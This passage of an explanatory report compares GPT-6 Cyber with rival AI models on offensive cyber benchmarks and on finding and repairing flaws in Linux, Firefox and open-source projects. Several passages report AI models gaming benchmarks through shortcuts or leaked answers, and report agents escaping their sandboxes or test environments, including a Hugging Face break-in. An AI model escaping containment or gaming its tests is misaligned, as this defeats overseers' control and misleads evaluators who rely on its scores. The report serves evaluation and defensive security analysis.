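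Anthropic's own ExploitGym results for later Mythos models would be closer in date, but the comparison would still be unfair if Anthropic and OpenAI used different harnesses, budgets or subsets of the tasks. A fair comparison would need one tester to run GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2 with the same tools and time limit, and with refusals reduced as far as each company allows.

Other evidence from the spring suggests that the gap between the two companies was smaller than a ratio of 2.8. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. It describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on those tests.

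### What do the British government's newest ranges add?

A week after publishing the Zero Energy results, UK AISI released *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares an open-weight model with an Anthropic one on three new cyber ranges. These ranges have stronger security measures than the institute's earlier ones. The two models performed about equally well, and neither completed the hardest range.

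Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs. UK AISI had just described Zero Energy as its hardest range to date, so it is probably the range that Mythos 5 never solved. If so, this result is the closest so far to a direct comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models on the same network.

However, Mythos 5 may have had less time than the Astra models, and it may have lacked the extra internal access they got by mistake.

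With those reservations, the ranges and CyScenarioBench both indicate that OpenAI's September model was better than Anthropic's June model at attacking a whole network. UK AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. It chose Mythos 5 to represent the best closed models of June because it wanted to measure how far behind open-weight models were.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5. That fits UK AISI's July estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months.

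These estimates give a rough idea of how long GPT-6 Cyber's abilities will stay restricted. If those abilities are about the same as Astra's, a gap of four to seven months from Astra's release on 3 September would put a comparable open-weight model between January and April 2027. AISI treats this interval as time for defenders with access to closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use similar models without safeguards.

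Kimi's result also suggests that open-weight models are getting better at long attacks. Irregular found GLM-5.2 technically comparable to its closed rivals on short, well-defined tasks, but less reliable and unable to finish any long attack. Cyber ranges also require sustained attacks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches a strong closed model on three of them. The ranges differ from Irregular's CyScenarioBench, so this doesn't prove that Kimi would do well on that test.

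### Do the wider rankings include GPT-6 Cyber?

BB Arena is a public ranking that tests models on websites and programming interfaces. A model gets no source code and no hints. It faces 100 private exercises, each with four stages that run from the first break-in to the end of the attack, and it must prove all four for the exercise to count. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) gave these leading scores on 25 November:

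| Model | Company | Exercises solved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 22 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 21 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 12 |

GPT-6 Cyber isn't among the leaders in BB Arena's ranking, but BB Arena probably hasn't tested it, because only organisations with special approval can use the model. The ranking also omits the other strongest security models. It includes Claude Opus 5 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, but not Mythos or Fable, and it has no Google models. It therefore can't help a company choose between GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2.

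The order of the models it does include is uncertain. A score of 22 is not meaningfully better than 21. Even the ten-exercise gap between first and fifth place is only about 1.9 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent samples.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 12, nine fewer than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Refusals might explain much of the gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol refuses almost all advanced security work under its ordinary restrictions. BB Arena reports refusals separately, and they are worth checking before using the main score to compare skill.

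The four-stage rule explains why even the best scores look low. A model that gets through each stage 70% of the time would complete only about a quarter of the exercises:

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 17 exercises at the first attempt and a total of 21 with retries. The models rank differently by cost. Hy4 Flash solved only nine exercises but was the cheapest, at $1.24 per success.

BB Arena has a commercial interest in low scores. It advertises similar exercises for training AI models, and low scores for the best models help to show that companies need those exercises. It has no obvious reason to favour one developer over another.

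Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm with large government contracts, publishes a ranking called the Cyber Weapon Index. Its 2026 paper *The Offensive Frontier* follows an attack on a network through seven stages, from gathering information to taking control of the whole domain (the computers and accounts that an organisation manages together). One leading model completed all seven stages against a real network by itself. Chinese models also showed meaningful attacking ability.

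The original index probably came out too early to include GPT-6 Cyber, since it covers the year's attacks only up to mid-August. Booz Allen has since tested newer models and revised some of the rankings, so it helps to check which edition a quoted ranking comes from.

Booz Allen argues that testing a model in isolation understates the danger, because an attacker uses it with a harness, tools and some freedom to act. Testing them together makes sense for judging risk, but it makes an index of this kind less useful for ranking models, because a weaker model with better tools can beat a stronger one. The firm also recommends that the United States invest quickly in AI for both attack and defence, work that it could expect to sell.

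Lists of benchmark leaders can also mislead by not making clear how few models took part. In June, Doroshenko listed GPT-5.5 first on two tests, with 93.1% on CVE-Bench, which covers 40 critical flaws in web applications, and 93.3% on OpenAI's cyber ranges. Only four models had scores on each test. The cyber ranges are also internal to OpenAI, so a rival couldn't enter without OpenAI's help.

### Which scores can be compared?

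In the table below, "comparable" means that one tester gave the models the same tasks under similar conditions. "Partly comparable" means that the tasks were probably similar but the dates, versions or safeguards may have differed.

| Pair of results | Test | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber 31.3%, GPT-6 Astra 33.3% | FrontierCyber | Comparable | Irregular gave the two models the same number of challenges, probably at the same time |
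| GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, Mythos Preview 17.5% | ExploitGym | Not comparable | Different testers and conditions, and models seven months apart |
| GPT-6 Cyber 31.3%, Mythos 5 36.7% | FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench | Not comparable | Different tests, though Irregular built both |
| GPT-6 Astra 59%, Mythos 5 36.7% | CyScenarioBench | Partly comparable | Irregular's suite in both cases, but at different dates and perhaps with different scenarios |
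| Mythos 5 36.7%, GPT-5.5 26% | CyScenarioBench | Comparable | Epoch AI's June figures are comparable across companies |
| GPT-6 Astra solved, Mythos 5 not solved | UK AISI's hardest range | Partly comparable | Probably the same range, but perhaps with different access or time |
| Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro about equal | UK AISI's three new ranges | Comparable | UK AISI compared them directly |
| Claude Opus 5 22%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12% | BB Arena | Partly comparable | Same exercises, but refusals may have lowered either score |

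Each of the fully comparable pairs leaves out either GPT-6 Cyber or the rival companies.

### How can cheating change a ranking?

A model cheats on a benchmark when it gets credit without doing the work the test is meant to measure. It might find a published solution, read an answer the testers left in a file by mistake, or use an easier flaw than the one in the task. Recovering a flag shows that the model reached the answer, but not how it got there.

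Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on a ranking. Suppose that one model honestly solves 30% of the tasks and finds a shortcut on a fifth of the rest. Another honestly solves only 20%, but finds a shortcut on two-fifths of the rest:

30% + 0.2 × 70% = 44%

20% + 0.4 × 80% = 52%

The weaker hacker comes out eight points ahead. Removing the shortcuts would reverse the order.

This matters for GPT-6 Cyber because OpenAI trained it to stay within its assigned limits. On a test that doesn't check for shortcuts, a less restrained rival could gain points that GPT-6 Cyber would miss by following the rules. ExploitGym includes such a check, but a company that ran it without the check could get a higher score for the same model.

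Models can also leave the test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' behaviour from "very low" to "low", partly because of incidents during cyber tests. According to Kovacs, Mythos 5.2 was less prone than before to escape its sandbox in controlled tests. If that holds elsewhere, its scores should be easier to trust and safer to collect.

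Testers have several ways to make cheating harder. BB Arena keeps its exercises private so that models can't learn the answers in training, and UK AISI cut off internet access during the Zero Energy runs. Irregular has experts examine how a model reached the flag. None of these measures fully prevents cheating. A private exercise can still contain an accidental shortcut, and Irregular's summer tests had internet access that the company didn't know about.

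Testers could also reasonably disagree about what counts as cheating, and so give the same model different scores. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbox escape in Irregular's test began with the developers' own fix. A test of unaided discovery should probably not give full credit for that, but a test of what an attacker could achieve should, because real attackers read fixes too.

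## How does GPT-6 Cyber compare with rivals at finding and fixing flaws for defenders?

No outside tester appears to have scored GPT-6 Cyber on defensive work, so there is no good evidence that it is better or worse than Anthropic's or Google's models at helping people secure their software. OpenAI reports that the model found large numbers of flaws in Linux and Firefox, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, has confirmed part of the Firefox work. Fixing flaws is much slower than finding them, and most of the reported flaws on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's public trackers remain unfixed.

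### What would a test of defence measure?

An attacker may need only one flaw. A defender has to find as many as possible, repair them without breaking the program, and get the repairs to users. A good test would measure each part of that job:

| Measure | What it means | Public figure for GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| True flaws found | Share of the real flaws that the model finds | 40.3% on OpenAI's web penetration test |
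| False alarms | Share of the model's reports that are wrong | None known |
| Severity | How much harm an attacker could do with the flaws | 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, by OpenAI's count |
| Correct patches | Share of fixes that close the flaw and leave the program working | None known |
| Accepted patches | Share of fixes that the software's maintainers adopt | None known |
| Time to repair | Time from discovery until users have the fix | None known |

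Statisticians call the first measure recall. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the web penetration score measured recall, so GPT-6 Cyber missed about 60% of the flaws in that test and GPT-6 Astra missed 68%.

Recall does not measure false alarms. A tool that flagged every line of a program would have perfect recall and be useless. Suppose a program has 100 real flaws. One tool files 50 reports, of which 40 are correct, and another files 1,000, of which 60 are correct. If each report takes an hour to check, the second tool finds 20 more flaws but its reports take 950 more hours to check, so a small volunteer project would be better off with the first.

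### What did OpenAI find in Linux?

On 4 November, the day before GPT-6 Cyber came out, OpenAI published *A thousand fewer paths to root*, about a single automated run against the Linux kernel. The run looked for local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone who already has limited access to a computer take full control of it. These flaws are dangerous on a server that many people share.

*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how the system divided the work among AI agents. Scout agents searched millions of lines of code for the parts most worth checking. Analyst agents read those parts and flagged suspicious logic. Triage agents then set up isolated virtual machines (simulated computers) to check whether each flaw was real. Exploit agents tried to turn the confirmed flaws into working attacks against modern kernel defences. The system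 also drafted patches for people to review.

It reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. Reproducing a flaw on a running machine removes many false alarms, so these counts are more reliable than a list of suspicious code. By launch, OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate patches and was still working on other fixes.

The run cost $1.2 million in API fees, the charges for using the model through OpenAI's programming interface. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts this at roughly $1,280 for each exploited flaw. That is also about $700 for each reproduced flaw and $3,900 for each critical finding that OpenAI had disclosed. The cost of each completed repair would be more useful to defenders, but it would have to include the time people spend checking and installing patches. Human researchers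 reviewed the Linux findings before OpenAI reported them, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws when OpenAI ran it in the same system, and GPT-6 Cyber exploited 5.7 times as many. Using the same system for both makes this the best-controlled comparison in either campaign, but both models are OpenAI's, so it doesn't show how GPT-6 Cyber compares with rivals. Some of the gap could also come from refusals if GPT-5.6 Sol still had some of its safeguards.

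The comparison also leaves out GPT-6 Astra. As on ExploitGym, much of the improvement may have come from Astra rather than from the extra security training. Running Astra in the same system would show how much.

### Were all the Linux flaws new, and are they fixed?

*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. If that means a third of the 948, about 630 were new.

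The others can still help defenders. Kernel developers face a constant stream of bugs, many of which look like ordinary faults until somebody shows that an attacker could use them. Developers can use a working exploit to decide which bugs to fix first. Publicly discussing an unfixed bug is also risky, because an attacker with a capable model could use the discussion to build an exploit.

OpenAI says that it "validated and generated patches" for the 948 flaws. Several headlines and summaries went further and described the flaws as fixed. Leong wrote that OpenAI had "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws, although the same article describes the patches as candidates for human review. Fadilpašić's headline uses "found and patched". OpenAI's own title, which refers to a thousand *fewer* paths, also suggests that the flaws have been fixed.

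A generated patch protects nobody until maintainers accept it and users install it. It may also be wrong. It can block only the input that the exploit used, leaving the flaw open to a slightly different one, or it can fix the flaw but slow the program down. OpenAI's report that Linux maintainers are moving quickly is encouraging, but the share of the model's patches that they accepted without changes would better measure its skill at repair.

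### How much of the Firefox work has Mozilla confirmed?

OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. According to Free Press Journal, Mozilla received evidence, repeatable tests and proposed patches for them, and began adding fixes soon afterwards. The model also identified 30 known Firefox issues that were more serious than people had thought.

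Mozilla's security advisory for Firefox 159 supports part of this. It credits OpenAI on 41 of the 167 bugs fixed in that version, or about a quarter. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's reports were useful, because Mozilla had no reason to fix bugs that weren't real.

But Mozilla doesn't name the model. OpenAI has several that can find flaws, and its staff could have used any or all of them. Some of the 41 may also be less serious bugs that OpenAI didn't include in its 81. Even if GPT-6 Cyber found all 41 and they are all among the 81, the advisory would confirm only about half of OpenAI's count. The rest may be in advisories for other versions, or Mozilla may not have fixed them yet.

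The Firefox results are better evidence of GPT-6 Cyber's value as a defensive tool than the Linux results, even though the Linux numbers are much larger. OpenAI says an outside body rated the severity of the Firefox flaws, and that body's published record shows completed fixes.

### What has Anthropic's Project Glasswing achieved?

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the closest equivalent to OpenAI's two campaigns. It began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview to help them secure their software.

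Anthropic says the flaws that Mythos Preview found were often subtle, and many were ten or twenty years old. The oldest at the time of its report was a now-patched 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Their age suggests that the model can find flaws that careful people have missed for a long time, which a count of flaws doesn't show.

Mythos Preview also built local privilege escalation exploits for Linux without human help, so Anthropic had a model capable of this kind of work about seven months before OpenAI published its Linux results. OpenAI's campaign stands out for its scale, but Anthropic may not have tried a $1.2 million run against the kernel.

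VulnCheck, a security firm, has examined how many of Anthropic's findings led to repairs. Infosecurity Magazine reported its critical review in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers:

217 / (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4.3%

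An outsider made this count, but from records that Anthropic keeps. The true share of repairs could be higher if maintainers fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, or if Anthropic is slow to record fixes. Only a very large error would change the conclusion that most of the flaws were still open.

### What has Google done?

Google's most relevant public figure comes from October 2025, when Google DeepMind said that CodeMender, its AI agent for fixing flaws, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Counting fixes that projects have accepted is stricter than counting patches a model has written. However, the figure is more than a year old, and Google has released much stronger models since.

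Sashiko, a tool by the Google researcher Roman Gushchin, reviews proposed changes to code. BestHub's *One Bash Script, One Weekend* reports that in a trial on a thousand real patches, Sashiko caught 53% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and developers later confirmed. A tool like this can stop a flaw from reaching users, which is cheaper than repairing it later. But 53% is another recall figure, so it doesn't count false alarms, and whether reviewers would want to use Sashiko every day depends on how many it raised.

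Neither result provides much information about GPT-6 Cyber. The tools do different jobs, and no one seems to have published a comparable count for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### Why can't these counts rank the models?

The counts come from different work, and each organisation decided for itself what to count:

| Work | Model or tool | Count | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | GPT-6 Cyber | 1,724 flaws reproduced, 948 exploited, 304 critical findings disclosed | OpenAI |
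| Firefox | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 new high-severity flaws | OpenAI, citing Mozilla's ratings |
| Firefox 159 | OpenAI model not named | 41 of 167 repaired bugs | Mozilla |
| Project Glasswing | Claude Mythos Preview and perhaps later models | 217 flaws marked fixed, 4,866 more reported | VulnCheck, from Anthropic's ledger |
| CodeMender, to October 2025 | Google DeepMind's repair agent | 72 fixes contributed | Google DeepMind |

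The targets differ in size and in how thoroughly people have already searched them. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, many of them in rarely examined drivers for unusual hardware. Finding ten flaws in a small, heavily studied encryption library could be a greater achievement than finding a hundred in neglected drivers.

Spending matters just as much, and few other organisations could afford OpenAI's $1.2 million search. An equally good model with a tenth of the budget would have found fewer flaws, though probably more than a tenth as many, because the easiest ones tend to turn up first.

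People also do a lot of the work, and the amount varies widely. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a recent project in which the company used its latest security models to find, confirm and fix flaws in its own systems, and assigned more than 250 people to help. At the other extreme, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a short script and a weekend of computing to find a Linux kernel flaw that had gone unnoticed for 23 years. A count of flaws from a project like OpenAI's reflects the skill of the staff as well as the model. Projects like Carlini's also need people, but later, to check the results. He had hundreds of further crashes that no one had yet checked.

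A company can truthfully report totals that differ by a factor of hundreds, depending on what it counts. VPN Central's *OpenAI says Codex Security scanned 1.2 million commits* reports that an earlier OpenAI tool scanned 1.2 million commits (recorded changes to code) and flagged more than 10,500 high-severity issues. At the time of the announcement, 14 of OpenAI's findings had CVEs, the reference numbers that identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue. The other issues weren't necessarily false, since many may have been in private code, which rarely gets a CVE, or still waiting for someone to check them.

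Ranking two models requires testing both on the same code, with the same budget, human help and rule for what counts as a flaw. OpenAI met most of these conditions when it compared GPT-6 Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol on Linux. No one appears to have compared GPT-6 Cyber with a Claude or Gemini model this way.

### Is discovery outrunning repair?

The most serious criticism of these programmes is that they find flaws much faster than people can fix them. Anthropic's ledger is one example. Another is Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects. The reported share of flaws fixed on Patch the Planet's public dashboard is under 25%.

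The first week's results show how the gap arises. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the firm cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers, who used models including the older GPT-5.5 Cyber and found hundreds of bugs. Across 19 projects, they filed 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 issues (problem reports). Many other findings were still going through coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the maintainers privately and give them time to prepare a fix.

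Even with a pull request, maintainers must check that the flaw is real and that the fix is right and doesn't break anything else. Trail of Bits acknowledges that maintainers are already stretched and have to separate real flaws from convincing false ones.

Better models have helped with false bug reports. According to BestHub, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, used to receive many worthless AI-written reports. By the spring of 2026, he was getting precise ones with line numbers, exploits he could reproduce and a full explanation of the cause.

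Even accurate reports become a problem when there are too many of them. Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, said that security reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, a more than tenfold increase, and that most were correct. Correct reports take maintainers longer to handle than obviously bad ones because each needs a repair.

### Does OpenAI's higher rate mean that it is better at repair?

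"Under 25%" could be several times Anthropic's 4.3%, but the two rates don't show which company's models write better patches. Patch the Planet pairs projects with engineers who help write the fixes. Anthropic's ledger covers a different set of flaws, and the two programmes may define "fixed" differently.

The age of the reports also has a large effect. Suppose that every flaw takes exactly 60 days to repair. If a programme has reported flaws at a steady rate for 180 days, all those from the first 120 days are fixed, or 67%. If another has been reporting for only 75 days, just those from the first 15 days are fixed:

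15 / 75 = 20%

Maintainers fix flaws equally fast in both cases, but the newer programme looks much worse. The rate also falls when a programme suddenly finds more flaws, even if maintainers are fixing more than ever. The median time from report to fix would be a fairer measure, as long as it accounted for flaws that are still open.

Nor is either figure a result for GPT-6 Cyber. Patch the Planet started in June with an older model, and Project Glasswing uses Anthropic's.

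### How do the laboratories respond?

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* accepts that "discovery alone does not protect users" and promises to reduce the burden on maintainers. Security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them, then help each project develop patches and tests. They also build workflows that the project can reuse after the first fixes.

This is a sensible response, but it moves some of the work from maintainers to paid engineers, whose time is also limited. If GPT-6 Cyber finds several times as many flaws as older models, those engineers will have several times as many reports to check.

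In the longer term, OpenAI aims to automate more of the repair. *Daybreak* (2026), published when OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5 Cyber, describes the goal as moving past discovery to "end-to-end patch automation". The company argues that fleets of AI agents will be able to exploit weaknesses long before a process that depends on people can find and patch them.

Automation could save a lot of time inside a single company, which controls its own code and can install a fix the same day. It helps less with open-source software. Maintainers are responsible for what they release, so they may reasonably refuse a patch that no person has understood. After they accept it, other companies have to include it in their products, and users have to install it. In the meantime, anyone can study the published fix to work out what the flaw was, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Irregular's test.

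Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders access to a powerful model first. This head start helps only if they can finish repairs before open-weight models catch up, because attackers using those models will find some of the same flaws and could exploit any that remain unfixed.

The laboratories still have reason to look for flaws, because the flaws exist whether or not a model has found them, and a private report at least gives the maintainers a chance to act. But finding a thousand flaws and fixing fifty may protect users less than finding two hundred and fixing them all, especially if the smaller programme chose the most dangerous ones.

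### Has anyone tested the patches, or the response to a break-in?

There seems to be no public outside test of the patches that GPT-6 Cyber or Astra writes. FrontierCyber doesn't measure repair. Irregular confirmed that the database flaw Astra discovered was present in several release lines, including the newest, but this is evidence about finding flaws, not fixing them.

Testing patches is practical. DARPA, the American military's research agency, did it in its AI Cyber Challenge, where automated systems competed to find and repair flaws. In the August 2025 final, they found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. A similar contest could now include GPT-6 Cyber, Mythos 5.2 and Google's best model.

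Testers should check that each patch stops the original exploit and variations the model has never seen, and that the program still passes its normal tests. Experienced maintainers could then review the patches without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, and say which they would accept.

Incident response, the work of investigating and stopping a break-in, would need another kind of test. The tester could stage an intrusion in a simulated network, give each model the logs, and ask it to work out how the intruder got in, which machines were affected and what to shut down. The score should penalise wrongly flagging machines as compromised, because disconnecting a healthy server can cost a company as much as a minor attack.

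No such result appears to exist for GPT-6 Cyber, which may also be the wrong OpenAI model to test for this. OpenAI places investigating break-ins in its Daybreak Blue tier and offers GPT-6 Cyber only in the Red tier, so many security teams that respond to attacks will be using GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra instead.
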